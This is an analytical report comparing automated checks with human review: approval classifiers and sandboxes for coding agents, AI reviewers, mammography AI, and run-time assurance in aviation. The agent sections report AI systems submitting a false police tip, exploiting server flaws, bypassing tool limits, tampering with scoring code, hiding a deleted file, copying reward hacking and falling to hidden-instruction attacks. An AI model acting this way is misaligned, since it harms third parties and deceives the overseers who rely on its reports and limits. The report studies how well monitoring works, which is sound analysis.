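Reviewing 10,000 cases for one minute each costs $5,000. If a check refers only 5% of them to reviewers, review costs $250 at the same pace. The referred cases are usually the difficult ones, and if each takes three minutes, review costs $750, which is still a saving of 85%. Whether the system is as safe as before depends on how many problems the reviewers would have caught in the other 9,500 cases.

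### What approval prompts catch

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex run commands on a developer's computer, where a bad command can delete files or publish a password. The usual safeguard is an approval prompt, which shows the user a command and waits for permission to run it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

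Most of those commands were probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that users were careless. Anthropic tested this more directly through a research vendor, which gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which suggests that repeated prompts made them less attentive.

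The testers stopped only six commands that the classifier allowed. Having a person review every command as well would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943 (89.0% to 89.6%), but it would also have brought back all the prompts.

Anthropic was evaluating its own product. The testers were also not protecting their own code, and developers who were might be more careful. But even if those developers were three times as vigilant, they would catch about 41% of dangerous commands, less than half the classifier's rate.

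### Sandboxes and automatic approval

A sandbox makes many permission prompts unnecessary. The operating system lets the agent's commands write only to certain folders and connect only to approved internet addresses. The user sets these limits once, and the agent asks for permission only when it needs to go beyond them. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced sandboxing for Claude Code, and in the company's internal tests it removed 84% of permission prompts.

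These limits hold however badly the agent behaves, but they restrict only where it can act. An agent can still damage a file it has permission to edit. As Anthropic warns in its documentation, it can also leak any data it can read if it has network access.

Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier to judge actions that fixed rules don't cover. The agent can read files and edit the project without a classifier call, since a developer can review and undo those edits. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to the classifier, which first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and then reasons at length only about actions it would block. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude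 Code brings in the user.

Anthropic measured the errors of the quick decision alone and of the two steps together.

| | Quick decision alone | Both steps |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Actions beyond what the user wanted, missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second step prevents about 810 false alarms per 10,000 actions but lets more dangerous actions through. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous and each false alarm takes ten seconds of a developer's time at $60 an hour. The second step then saves about $135 per 10,000 actions and misses about one more dangerous action. It saves money overall only if a missed action causes an average loss of less than about $130. The true limit is probably lower, because the agent usually recovers from a false alarm without asking anyone.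 Losing a scratch file costs less than that, but losing a production database costs far more, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

The 17% figure is also uncertain. It comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from under 10% to about 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had approved. For example, it could treat a request to tidy up a code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

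*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for OpenAI's Codex. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. A separate reviewing model approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found another way to continue after four of the denials and asked the user about the other three. If a person had to approve all 720 actions at ten seconds each, it would take two hours, while answering three questions would take six minutes, even at two minutes each.

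In synthetic tests, the reviewing model caught 90.3% of cases in which the agent went too far and 99.3% of attempts to hijack the agent to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. When the test included other attacks, such as deleting or altering data, the hijacking figure fell to 90.2%, though some of the missed actions were minor. Trębacz and colleagues warn that attackers have misled the reviewer. It also reviews only actions that leave the sandbox, so it is a poor defence against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

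The reviewing model adds its own cost. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a customer complains that the reviewer accounts for far more turns than the models their company chose. At Opus 5.5's price, reading 42,000 new tokens costs about 17 cents, as much as ten seconds of the $60-an-hour developer's time. Caching should keep most reviews well below that. In August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging individual and team subscribers for its classifier and now bears that cost itself.

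Whether automatic approval saves labour depends on what the developer did before. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission prompts turned off. For developers who worked that way, auto mode adds some cost and makes the agent safer. For those who carefully reviewed every command, it saves time but is arguably less safe, as Anthropic concedes. For those who clicked "approve" by reflex, it is probably both cheaper and safer.

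Some evidence also comes from real use. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of tasks they were doing.

### Failures that went unnoticed

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was performing sample tasks on randomly selected web pages in an Anthropic test. One page described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and included a police tip form. The model invented a sighting of a suspect and submitted it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model's instructions prohibited logins, purchases and destructive submissions, but not form submissions in general.

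Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police learned of it on 7 October, 81 days after the submission, and called the delay unacceptable. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police website had marked the tip as spam, so no investigator acted on it.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, or reached data that required a token or a fee. Claude also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal, but it turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches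 such behaviour.

These were internal tests, so they provide little evidence of how often auto mode fails for customers. But the false tip shows that an agent can cause trouble without breaking any explicit instruction. A classifier that checks actions against what the user authorised might also have allowed the form.

A sandbox can fail too if someone sets it up wrongly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet.

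To look for more cases, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The search found no other incidents as serious as the first four. At $30 an hour and one minute per transcript, human review would cost $4.6 million for the flagged transcripts and about $240 million for all of them. Anthropic could hardly have done this search by hand, but automation made it affordable.

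But an earlier, narrower search had missed a set of transcripts containing an incident from January 2026, which Anthropic did not find until August. Late detection may be acceptable when a mistake is easy to reverse. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment before they run, ends the task and alerts a person.

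### How much more a monitor must catch

A developer who replaces a well-behaved model with a cheaper one may need a much better monitor. If a model cheats in some share of its runs, the share with an undetected cheat is

undetected cheating = cheating rate × (1 − share caught)

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's cheaper line of models, cheated in 62.8%, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work. In one example, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

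The table shows the share of cheats a monitor would have to catch for each model to do as well as Astra.

| Model | Runs with cheating | To match Astra without a monitor | To match Astra with a monitor that catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 27% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 90% | 99.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 95.7% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 98.7% | 99.9% |

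Anthropic's classifier caught 89% of cases in its experiment. A monitor that good would leave undetected cheating in 6.9% of Flash's runs, more than eight times Astra's rate of cheating with no monitor.

Even a monitor that catches enough cheats leaves the developer with a lot of work to redo. Suppose that Flash costs a tenth as much per run as Astra, and that a free monitor catches 98.7% of Flash's cheats with no false alarms. Astra then has to redo 62% of the runs, so the total cost is 72% of using Astra alone. An equally cheap model that cheated in only 8% of runs would need a monitor that catches 90% of cheats, and would bring the cost down to about 17%. A cheap model that cheats less therefore saves money because it needs a less sensitive monitor and fewer of its runs have to be repeated.

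The same problem appeared in a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which hid malicious instructions in material that agents read. The attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 19.03% of attempts without OpenAI's reviewing model and 5.83% with it, so the reviewer stopped about 69% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The attacks succeeded against recent Claude models with no extra safeguards in an average of 0.09% of attempts. OpenAI's reviewer would have had to stop 99.5% of the otherwise successful attacks to match that rate. OpenAI has since updated the reviewer, which may have narrowed the gap.

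Cheating rates also depend on the test, so a developer may see different rates in ordinary work. The UK's AI Security Institute used an automated monitor to look for cheating in cybersecurity tests, and regards its results as lower bounds. The rates included 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

In a team of agents, the rate of cheating may rise as agents copy each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Even after seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected, 34% of agents cheated. A developer would probably have to hide rejected work from the other agents to keep cheating from exceeding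 the rate found in tests of a single agent.

### Breast screening in Sweden

Medicine has better evidence on what happens when an automatic check replaces some human review. In Sweden, as in much of Europe, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram (a breast X-ray). They find cancer in only about five of every 1,000 women, so they spend most of their time reading images of healthy women.

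A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard double reading or to screening supported by AI. In the AI group, software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, so the software never cleared a scan alone. The radiologists could see the score, and on higher-risk scans the software marked suspicious areas.

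If a tenth of the scans get the top score, the average number of readings per woman falls from 2 to 1.1, a cut of 45%. In the interim results, which covered about 80,000 women, radiologists made 46,345 readings in the AI group and 83,231 in the other, a cut of 44%.

Gommers and colleagues published the final results in The Lancet in January 2026. They followed the women for two years to count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. Some are tumours that the radiologists missed, and others grew after the scan.

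| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

False alarms were equally common in the two groups. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant, and the results are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers had decided before the trial to accept an increase of at most 20%, so the AI group met the safety target. The trial is a rare direct test of the supervised baseline, with less human work and a stated limit on how much safety could decline.

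The 80.5% figure is hard to interpret because radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the additional tumours would therefore probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may make treatment easier and more successful. But some might never have caused harm, in which case those women were treated unnecessarily. The trial was not designed to show whether fewer women die.

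The breast screening trial is still the strongest study of reduced human review discussed here. Random assignment makes the two groups of women comparable, whereas Claude Code users chose their own approval mode. The trial also tested the whole system with real patients and compared it with normal practice. Interval cancers appear regardless of what the software predicted, so they can reveal its mistakes. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the researchers could count only the dangerous commands they had planted.

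The design cannot separate the effects of the software's two functions, choosing the number of readers and marking suspicious areas. The marks may have helped one radiologist find cancers that two would have missed. A clinic that used the score only to drop the second reader might get the same reduction in work with worse detection.

### What the trial leaves open

The trial measured readings and cancers but not costs, so the financial saving depends on the price of the software. AI support saved about 0.92 readings per woman. If a radiologist reads 50 scans an hour and costs $150 an hour, each reading costs $3, and the saving is about $2.76 per woman. A clinic that pays more than that for the software spends more on screening than it would without it. The software may still be worth the price if it prevents expensive late treatment, or if the clinic cannot hire enough radiologists. A full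 cost-effectiveness analysis would also have to include the cost of treating the additional cancers.

In the United States, one radiologist normally reads each mammogram. The Swedish system would raise the average to about 1.1 readings, and the clinic would also have to pay for the software. It might detect more cancers, but it would not save reading time.

The trial also used one AI product in one region of Sweden, with fairly experienced radiologists. A hospital with different X-ray machines or a newer version of the software would need some evidence of its own, which adds to the fixed cost.

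Radiologists' skills may change as well. Those in the trial had trained under double reading, but their successors will read fewer scans and may come to trust a low score too readily, just as developers learned to click "approve". A decline would show up in interval cancers only after a year or two. A clinic could get an earlier warning by sending a random 5% of low-risk scans to a second radiologist without telling the first. This would add about 0.045 readings per woman, or 14 cents at the same prices, which is about a twentieth of the saving.

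## Verified limits on flight systems

A check on a flight system often has to act before anyone can review the problem, because an aircraft heading for the ground may have only seconds left. A second radiologist, by contrast, can read a scan the next day.

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled up, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) uses this rescue to introduce run-time assurance, in which a safety system can override an untrusted controller, here the pilot. The same arrangement can supervise a neural network or a cheap autopilot, so a manufacturer may be able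 to use either without proving that it always works.

### When the backup takes over

The untrusted controller flies the aircraft most of the time. Before each of its commands takes effect, a monitor uses the aircraft's position and speed to predict whether the backup controller could still keep the aircraft safe if it took over a moment later. If so, the command goes through unchanged; otherwise, a switch disconnects the untrusted controller and the backup takes over. The untrusted controller can resume control once the aircraft is well inside its limits.

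The monitor has to act before the danger itself arrives. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not crashed yet, but no controller can save it. Hobbs and colleagues therefore separate the states that are acceptable now from the smaller set of states in which the backup can keep the vehicle out of trouble indefinitely. For a vehicle approaching an obstacle,

highest safe speed = √(2 × braking rate × distance)

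A drone that can brake at 5 metres per second squared may fly at up to 20 metres per second when it is 40 metres from a wall. If the monitor checks only every half second, the drone can travel up to 10 metres before the backup reacts, so the limit at 40 metres falls to 17.7 metres per second. In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues (2024) give a computer-checked proof of the general scheme, treating the untrusted controller as a black box. When applied to a particular drone, the proof also shows how often the drone's sensors must take readings.

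A weak backup restricts the whole system. If the backup in the example brakes at only 2.5 metres per second squared, the speed limit is 14.1 metres per second even with no delay, and the monitor will interrupt a fast controller that might have been safe. If the backup takes over too often, the system has the expense of two controllers but only the performance of the worse one. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, address this problem by switching among several backups, which gives the untrusted controller more room to operate.

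Engineers can calculate the safe region before the flight, or the monitor can simulate the backup's manoeuvre during it, as the F-16's system does. Calculating the region in advance leaves the aircraft little computing to do, but becomes impractical for complicated vehicles. Simulating one manoeuvre is usually manageable, although predictions become less accurate further ahead. The simulation must also end with the aircraft in a state it can safely maintain, such as on the ground for a drone with rotors or circling for an aeroplane.

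### From Simplex to an aviation standard

This design began as the Simplex architecture, named in 1998. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was originally meant to let engineers test new controllers and update them while the system was running. Lui Sha developed the idea in a 2001 paper on using simplicity to control complexity. Crenshaw (2008) describes the architecture as a general way to combine two algorithms and get the safety of one with the features of the other.

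For a task such as sorting a list, it is enough to check the finished result exactly and, if it fails, run a slower program that has been proven correct. A flight controller is harder to supervise because nobody can undo a bad turn, so the monitor has to predict failures as well as detect them.

ASTM International, a standards organisation, published F3269, a standard for run-time assurance, in 2017 and revised it in 2021. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain the reasoning behind the revision in *ASTM F3269*. The monitor, the switch and the backup all need the level of assurance that the untrusted function would have needed on its own, which is the highest level if a failure could kill people. Designers also have to show that, at every point where the untrusted function may operate, a monitor can detect its misbehaviour and a backup can keep the aircraft safe. Where there is a gap, they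 must add a monitor or a backup, or exclude that region from the operational design domain.

In *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, published by NASA, Brat and Pai (2023) point out that aviation already uses similar checks, such as GPS receivers that compare satellite signals to find a faulty one. They recommend that the conditions that make the main system fail should not also disable the monitor or the backup. For example, a monitor that reads the same broken speed sensor as the autopilot would be of little use.

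*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (October 2026) still uses Simplex as the basis for limiting controllers that use machine learning. *GURU* (November 2026), a paper on automation for critical systems, cites uses in flight control and spacecraft. It also lists a joint standard for learned components, from the industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE, as still in development.

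### Where the saving should arise

Certifying flight software is expensive because the manufacturer has to document and test every stage of development to a strict standard. Run-time assurance should reduce this cost by limiting the strictest work to a small monitor, switch and backup. The rest of the system can then use parts that could not be certified on their own. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) gives the example of automotive components, which may have a long service record but lack the paperwork required in aviation.

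The saving could grow with each update. Hobbs and colleagues note that engineers do not need to verify the safeguards again when they change the main controller, and that a more complex controller does not make the safeguards harder to verify. ASTM also expects faster design changes to lower costs and shorten schedules.

How much a manufacturer saves depends on what the regulator still requires of the untrusted part. ASTM's standard supports the use of functions that have not gone through the usual development checks, but warns designers against using run-time assurance to make up for a poor design. Brat and Pai go further, saying the main system must still meet all its assurance obligations because the safeguards may interact with it in unexpected ways.

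Suppose fully certifying a complex controller costs $5 million per version, while certifying a monitor and backup costs $3 million once. The table uses these invented figures to show the total cost of each approach.

| | One version | Five versions |
|---|---|---|
| Full certification, no monitor or backup | $5 million | $25 million |
| Certified monitor and backup, with $0.5 million of testing per controller version | $3.5 million | $5.5 million |
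| Certified monitor and backup, with full certification of the controller as well | $8 million | $28 million |

With light testing, the manufacturer saves $1.5 million on the first version and $19.5 million over five. If the controller must still meet all its certification obligations, the monitor and backup add $3 million to the cost. They may still be worth having for safety, but they don't replace any of the certification work. A regulator could also choose requirements between these two, and the manufacturer might then need several versions to break even.

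### Cheap autopilots for small aircraft

The most concrete proposal for saving money this way concerns private aeroplanes. Staff from NASA, the US Air Force and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) helped write *Certification strategies using run-time safety assurance for part 23 autopilot systems* (Hook, Clark and colleagues, 2016). The paper reports that even a simple, dated autopilot cost $20,000 to $25,000 to install on a Cessna 182, sometimes more than the aircraft was worth. Cheap autopilots already existed for experimental aircraft, but their makers had not paid for full certification.

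The group proposed adding a certified monitor to one of these cheap autopilots. The monitor would disconnect the autopilot and return control to the pilot before the aircraft reached an unsafe state. This is economical because the pilot, who serves as the backup, is already on board, trained and licensed.

Loss of control caused over 40% of fatal accidents in small aircraft. An aviation safety committee had estimated that installing autopilots in the more than 100,000 private aircraft equipped for instrument flight would halve such accidents at night and in poor visibility. Equipping 100,000 aircraft would cost $2 billion to $2.5 billion, or $20,000 to $25,000 each, which most owners of older aircraft would not pay. Without the monitor, their pilots would usually fly by hand, so the monitor makes a safer aircraft affordable.

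However, the pilot may be a poor backup in these accidents. Pilots need the autopilot most when they have lost all sense of direction in cloud, which is also when they may be least able to take over from it. Hook and colleagues recognise this difficulty and suggest alternatives such as a whole-aircraft parachute, which would add to the cost.

Their first tests used small drones, whose autopilots received deliberately unreliable position data. When the reported position jumped by more than a set amount, the monitor gave control to a human pilot. The switch worked, but it happened so often and so smoothly that it was sometimes unclear who was flying. The researchers concluded that the system needed to alert the pilot promptly and forcefully.

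### Has anyone measured the saving?

In *Establishing the Assurance Efficacy of Automated Risk Mitigation Strategies*, NASA researchers Neogi, Young and Dill propose a way to compare such safeguards. They define "assurance efficacy" as the reduction in operational risk that a safeguard achieves for a particular hazard. They also want designers to consider the time and money needed to verify the safeguard, and the uncertainty that remains afterwards.

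The team applied the idea to a small drone with an off-the-shelf autopilot. Separate software watched for hazards such as a low battery or an approaching no-fly zone, and could tell the autopilot to hover, return or land. NASA developed this software to its own standards but did not require the same of the autopilot. The team identified more than 90,000 possible test cases for the added software, of which 472 were relevant failures. Removing duplicates left 92, all of which the team tested. Testing that many cases is manageable, so a small safety layer can be easier to check than a whole flight system.

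Neogi and colleagues compared the safeguards only qualitatively. They warn that a single score could mislead, since one safeguard might greatly reduce a deadly hazard while another modestly reduces several minor ones. They do not compare the cost of their approach with the cost of conventional autopilot certification.

Hook and colleagues, Nagarajan and colleagues, and ASTM also expect savings, but none reports a measured one. To measure savings directly, a manufacturer would have to certify the same function both ways, which it has little reason to pay for. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that run-time assurance can raise costs, because it adds parts that can fail, evidence to collect and more ways for an attacker to get in. They advise against it when a simple controller could do the job.

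### Collision avoidance on a small computer

Run-time assurance could reduce certification costs, and a related method aims to reduce hardware costs. ACAS X is a family of systems that tell a pilot or a drone how to avoid another aircraft. Its designers calculated in advance how desirable each manoeuvre would be in every situation and stored the scores in a table. The version for drones, ACAS Xu, can order turns as well as climbs and descents.

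The table is too big for aircraft computers. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (August 2026), a German Aerospace Center study, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues report that the raw calculations fill hundreds of gigabytes. Even after a reduction by a factor of about 180, the table for turns exceeds 2 GB, and running the system would take at least 4 GiB (about 4.3 GB) of memory. The latest versions of one widely used flight computer have 512 MB.

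Small neural networks can approximate the table in much less space, but they can make mistakes where accuracy matters most. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) tested five of the 45 networks in a widely studied set against the original tables. The networks agreed with the tables 92% to 99% of the time when the correct advice was to do nothing, but only 57% to 70% of the time when the aircraft needed to turn. Most situations call for no action, so average accuracy can be high despite these errors.

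One response is to prove that a network has certain properties. Reluplex, a program that checks a network's behaviour over a range of inputs at once, proved ten such properties for early ACAS Xu networks. The computing it needs grows exponentially with network size, so it is practical only for small networks and limited ranges of inputs. Proving these properties also does little to show whether the network matches the table everywhere else.

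Boniol and colleagues also found that four of the ten properties failed in at least one of the five original tables. Reluplex had proved the properties for only some of the networks, so its results were not necessarily wrong. But a proof that a network obeys a rule is hard to interpret if the table the network is meant to copy breaks that rule. Amazon's engineers had a similar difficulty when their first specifications did not match the old authorization engine.

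### Safety nets

A safety net corrects the network's mistakes. After training, the developer runs the network on every entry in the original table and stores the correct answer wherever the network is wrong. In flight, the system checks these stored answers first and uses the network's answer only if it finds none for the current situation.

The combined system matches the original at every grid point, meaning every combination of values in the table. As with an exact check, an inaccurate network is just as safe as an accurate one but needs more corrections, so the developer can choose whichever design takes the least memory.

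Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for two simplified, open-source versions of the system, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. Training on one workstation took 77 hours for turns and 269 hours for climbs and descents. The last row of the table below is a calculation for comparison that assumes one byte per piece of advice.

| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
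| Points the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Plain list of the correct advice | 2.1 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

The totals are about 860 and 18 times smaller than 4 GiB, and both systems fit on current flight computers. For certification, the complete check also replaces a statistical estimate of the network's behavior with a guarantee at every grid point. This satisfies several objectives in the European regulator's guidance on machine learning without a separate round of testing.

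The comparison with 4 GiB is misleading, however, because that figure is for the real ACAS X, while the safety nets cover much smaller tables and keep only the final advice, not the scores behind it. A plain list of that advice would need less memory than either safety net. For turns, the networks alone take up more space than the list. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more efficient format for the corrections would shrink the system for climbs and descents to about 20 MiB, which would be smaller than the list, but by less than a factor of two.

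Safety nets may be more useful for larger tables. The researchers estimate that the full specification for turns has about 1.2 billion grid points for each network, about 22,000 times as many as the 53,792 in the simplified version. If the error rate stayed at 0.35%, the corrections for one network would take about 880 MB in the current format and 55 MB in the efficient one, while a plain list would take 1.2 GB. Even in the efficient format, corrections for 40 networks, the number in the simplified version, would take 2.2 GB, more than four times the flight computer's memory. The study shows that the method can guarantee correct answers, but not that the full system would fit in that memory.

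The guarantee also covers only the grid points. A real aircraft is almost always between points, and the system rounds the aircraft's situation to the nearest one. The original tables instead blended the scores of neighbouring points. An earlier safety net gave a stronger guarantee by checking whole regions between the points. However, it held the aircraft's speeds constant, and its networks took up at least 122 MB.

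### Compression without a neural network

Boniol and colleagues used binary decision diagrams to compress the tables without losing any information. Such a diagram works like a flow chart of yes-or-no questions about the situation, which is encoded in binary digits. When two branches lead to the same further questions and answers, the diagram stores that part only once. This method suits collision-avoidance tables because neighbouring situations usually call for the same advice.

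The size depends heavily on the order of the questions. For one table, a better order reduced the number of questions from 902,180 to 483,638. The team also numbered the distances, angles and speeds so that neighbouring values differ in only one binary digit, which makes branches more likely to match.

Each of the five tables covers nearly 90 million situations and takes up 944 MB. The diagrams replace them with programs of 1.8 to 2.8 MB each, about 12 MB in all. Much of this reduction comes from dropping the scores, so Boniol and colleagues use about 94 MB per table as the fair comparison. The diagrams are still 34 to 52 times smaller than that. They cover about 200 times as many situations as the German safety net for turns and use about two and a half times the memory.

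The team checked the resulting program against every entry in the tables and found no differences. The program ran on small, inexpensive circuit boards that could not hold the original tables. On the slowest board, an answer took 7 microseconds on average, compared with 514 for a neural network. The speed makes little practical difference because ACAS X updates its advice only about once a second. The lower memory requirement could let a manufacturer use cheaper hardware or keep an existing flight computer, but neither study estimates the savings.

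ACAS Xu avoids several aircraft at once by combining the scores for each one. The diagrams don't include these scores, so they can handle only one other aircraft at a time, and adding the scores would make the diagrams much larger. The safety nets also discard the scores, so they probably have the same limitation. When there is only one other aircraft, though, the evidence for exact compression is currently stronger, and a manufacturer that uses it has no neural network to certify.

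### Twin-engine airliners over the ocean

Airlines have relied on similar reasoning for much longer. A twin-engine airliner that loses an engine can fly on the other one, but it needs an airport within reach. For many years, US rules kept twins within 60 minutes of an airport. According to The Flying Engineer, an aviation blog, this closed many ocean routes to them, so four-engine aircraft such as the Boeing 747 dominated long flights. These aircraft burned more fuel and cost more to maintain.

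The rules for extended operations (ETOPS) let twin-engine aircraft fly further from an airport if their engines have proved reliable and the airline meets stricter maintenance and operating requirements. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) brought the American requirements for aircraft, engines and airlines into one set of regulations. An ETOPS limit resembles the boundary in run-time assurance, because both require the aircraft to stay where its backup can bring it to safety. But under ETOPS the airline plans for this before take-off, and the evidence comes from engine records rather than a proof.

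If an aircraft flies at 400 knots on one engine, a 60-minute limit allows it to operate within 400 nautical miles of a suitable airport. A 240-minute limit extends this to 1,600 nautical miles and covers 16 times the area. The longer limit also gives the second engine more time to fail. If failures are independent, the chance of losing both engines on a flight is roughly

2 × (failures per engine-hour)² × flight hours × diversion hours

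The chance of losing both engines depends on the square of the failure rate, so halving that rate makes up for a fourfold increase in diversion time, such as from 60 minutes to 240. Suppose each engine fails once in 100,000 hours, the flight lasts ten hours and a diversion takes four. Both engines would then fail on about one in 125 million flights. If engines failed ten times as often, it would be about one in 1.25 million. Permission for longer diversions therefore depends on demonstrated reliability, and airlines have to keep monitoring their engines after they get it.

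The FAA says that extended operations save time and fuel. Consistent with this, airlines have replaced the four-engine 747-400 with the twin-engine Boeing 777-300ER and, more recently, the Airbus A350-1000, according to the trade magazine Aircraft Commerce. But the difference in fuel use between these aircraft would overstate what the rules saved, because the twins are also newer designs with better engines. A fair estimate would require comparing aircraft of the same generation and subtracting the cost of the extra maintenance and monitoring.

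That cost is partly fixed. If a twin-engine jet saved $10,000 per ocean crossing and the ETOPS programme cost $5 million a year, an airline with one crossing a day would lose about $1.4 million a year, while one with two a day would gain $2.3 million.

The longer limits were also controversial. AVweb's *ETOPS Mania* describes a dispute over an extension towards 240 minutes, which Boeing wanted and Airbus opposed. Both companies had commercial interests, since Airbus sold a four-engine airliner, the A340. Airbus objected that a twin might have to fly for hours on one engine with a tired, overworked crew, and that volcanic ash could stop several engines at once. Ash can stop four engines as easily as two, so it is a stronger argument for staying near an airport than for carrying more engines. It also shows the limits of the formula, because engines can fail together however reliable each one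 is on its own. Contaminated fuel or the same maintenance mistake on both engines could have the same effect.

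## Restricted operating areas for driverless vehicles

A driverless taxi company limits where its cars drive, much as ETOPS rules limit twin-engine airliners to routes where they can still reach an airport on one engine. The company states the conditions in which its cars can drive safely, collects evidence that they can, and keeps them out of all other conditions. If the evidence is good enough, the company can remove the driver, whose pay is usually the largest cost of a taxi ride.

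### Setting and enforcing the limits

A developer usually sets the limits of a vehicle's operational design domain by mapping the streets in detail, driving them with a person behind the wheel, and looking for situations that the software handles badly. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, opened its first public service without drivers in 2020, in about 50 square miles of suburban Phoenix where the roads are wide and mostly dry. It now operates in 15 US cities. Its expansion process includes closed-course trials and phased tests on public roads, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

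Aurora, which automates long-distance trucks, adds one route at a time. Aurora's *Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) describes a 600-mile route from Fort Worth to El Paso, for which the company had to show that its trucks could cope with dust storms. The trucks slow down when they detect one. By May 2026 the network had 12 routes. Aurora's *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) reports that the company validated driverless trips between Dallas and Laredo within six weeks of its first supervised runs there.

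Software can enforce some of these limits exactly. For example, the route planner rejects any trip that crosses a geofence, which is a boundary on the map. Limits involving rain, fog and roadworks are harder to enforce because the car has to detect these conditions with its sensors. If the sensors miss a road closure, the software does not register that the car has left its domain. Carrying several kinds of sensor reduces this risk, but the software can still misinterpret their data.

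The usual fallback is to stop safely at the side of the road. Aurora (2026) told US Senator Edward Markey that a truck would pull off the freeway by itself if it requested remote help and nobody answered. A car that stops in a freeway lane becomes a hazard. Waymo's letter to Markey describes a tool that lets a remote worker move such a car onto the shoulder at 2 miles per hour. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

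A regulator can also specify the operating domain in a permit. California requires one permit from its Department of Motor Vehicles and another from its Public Utilities Commission before a company can charge passengers for driverless rides. Texas had no comparable permit when Tesla started its taxi service there in 2025.

### Arguing for an empty driver's seat

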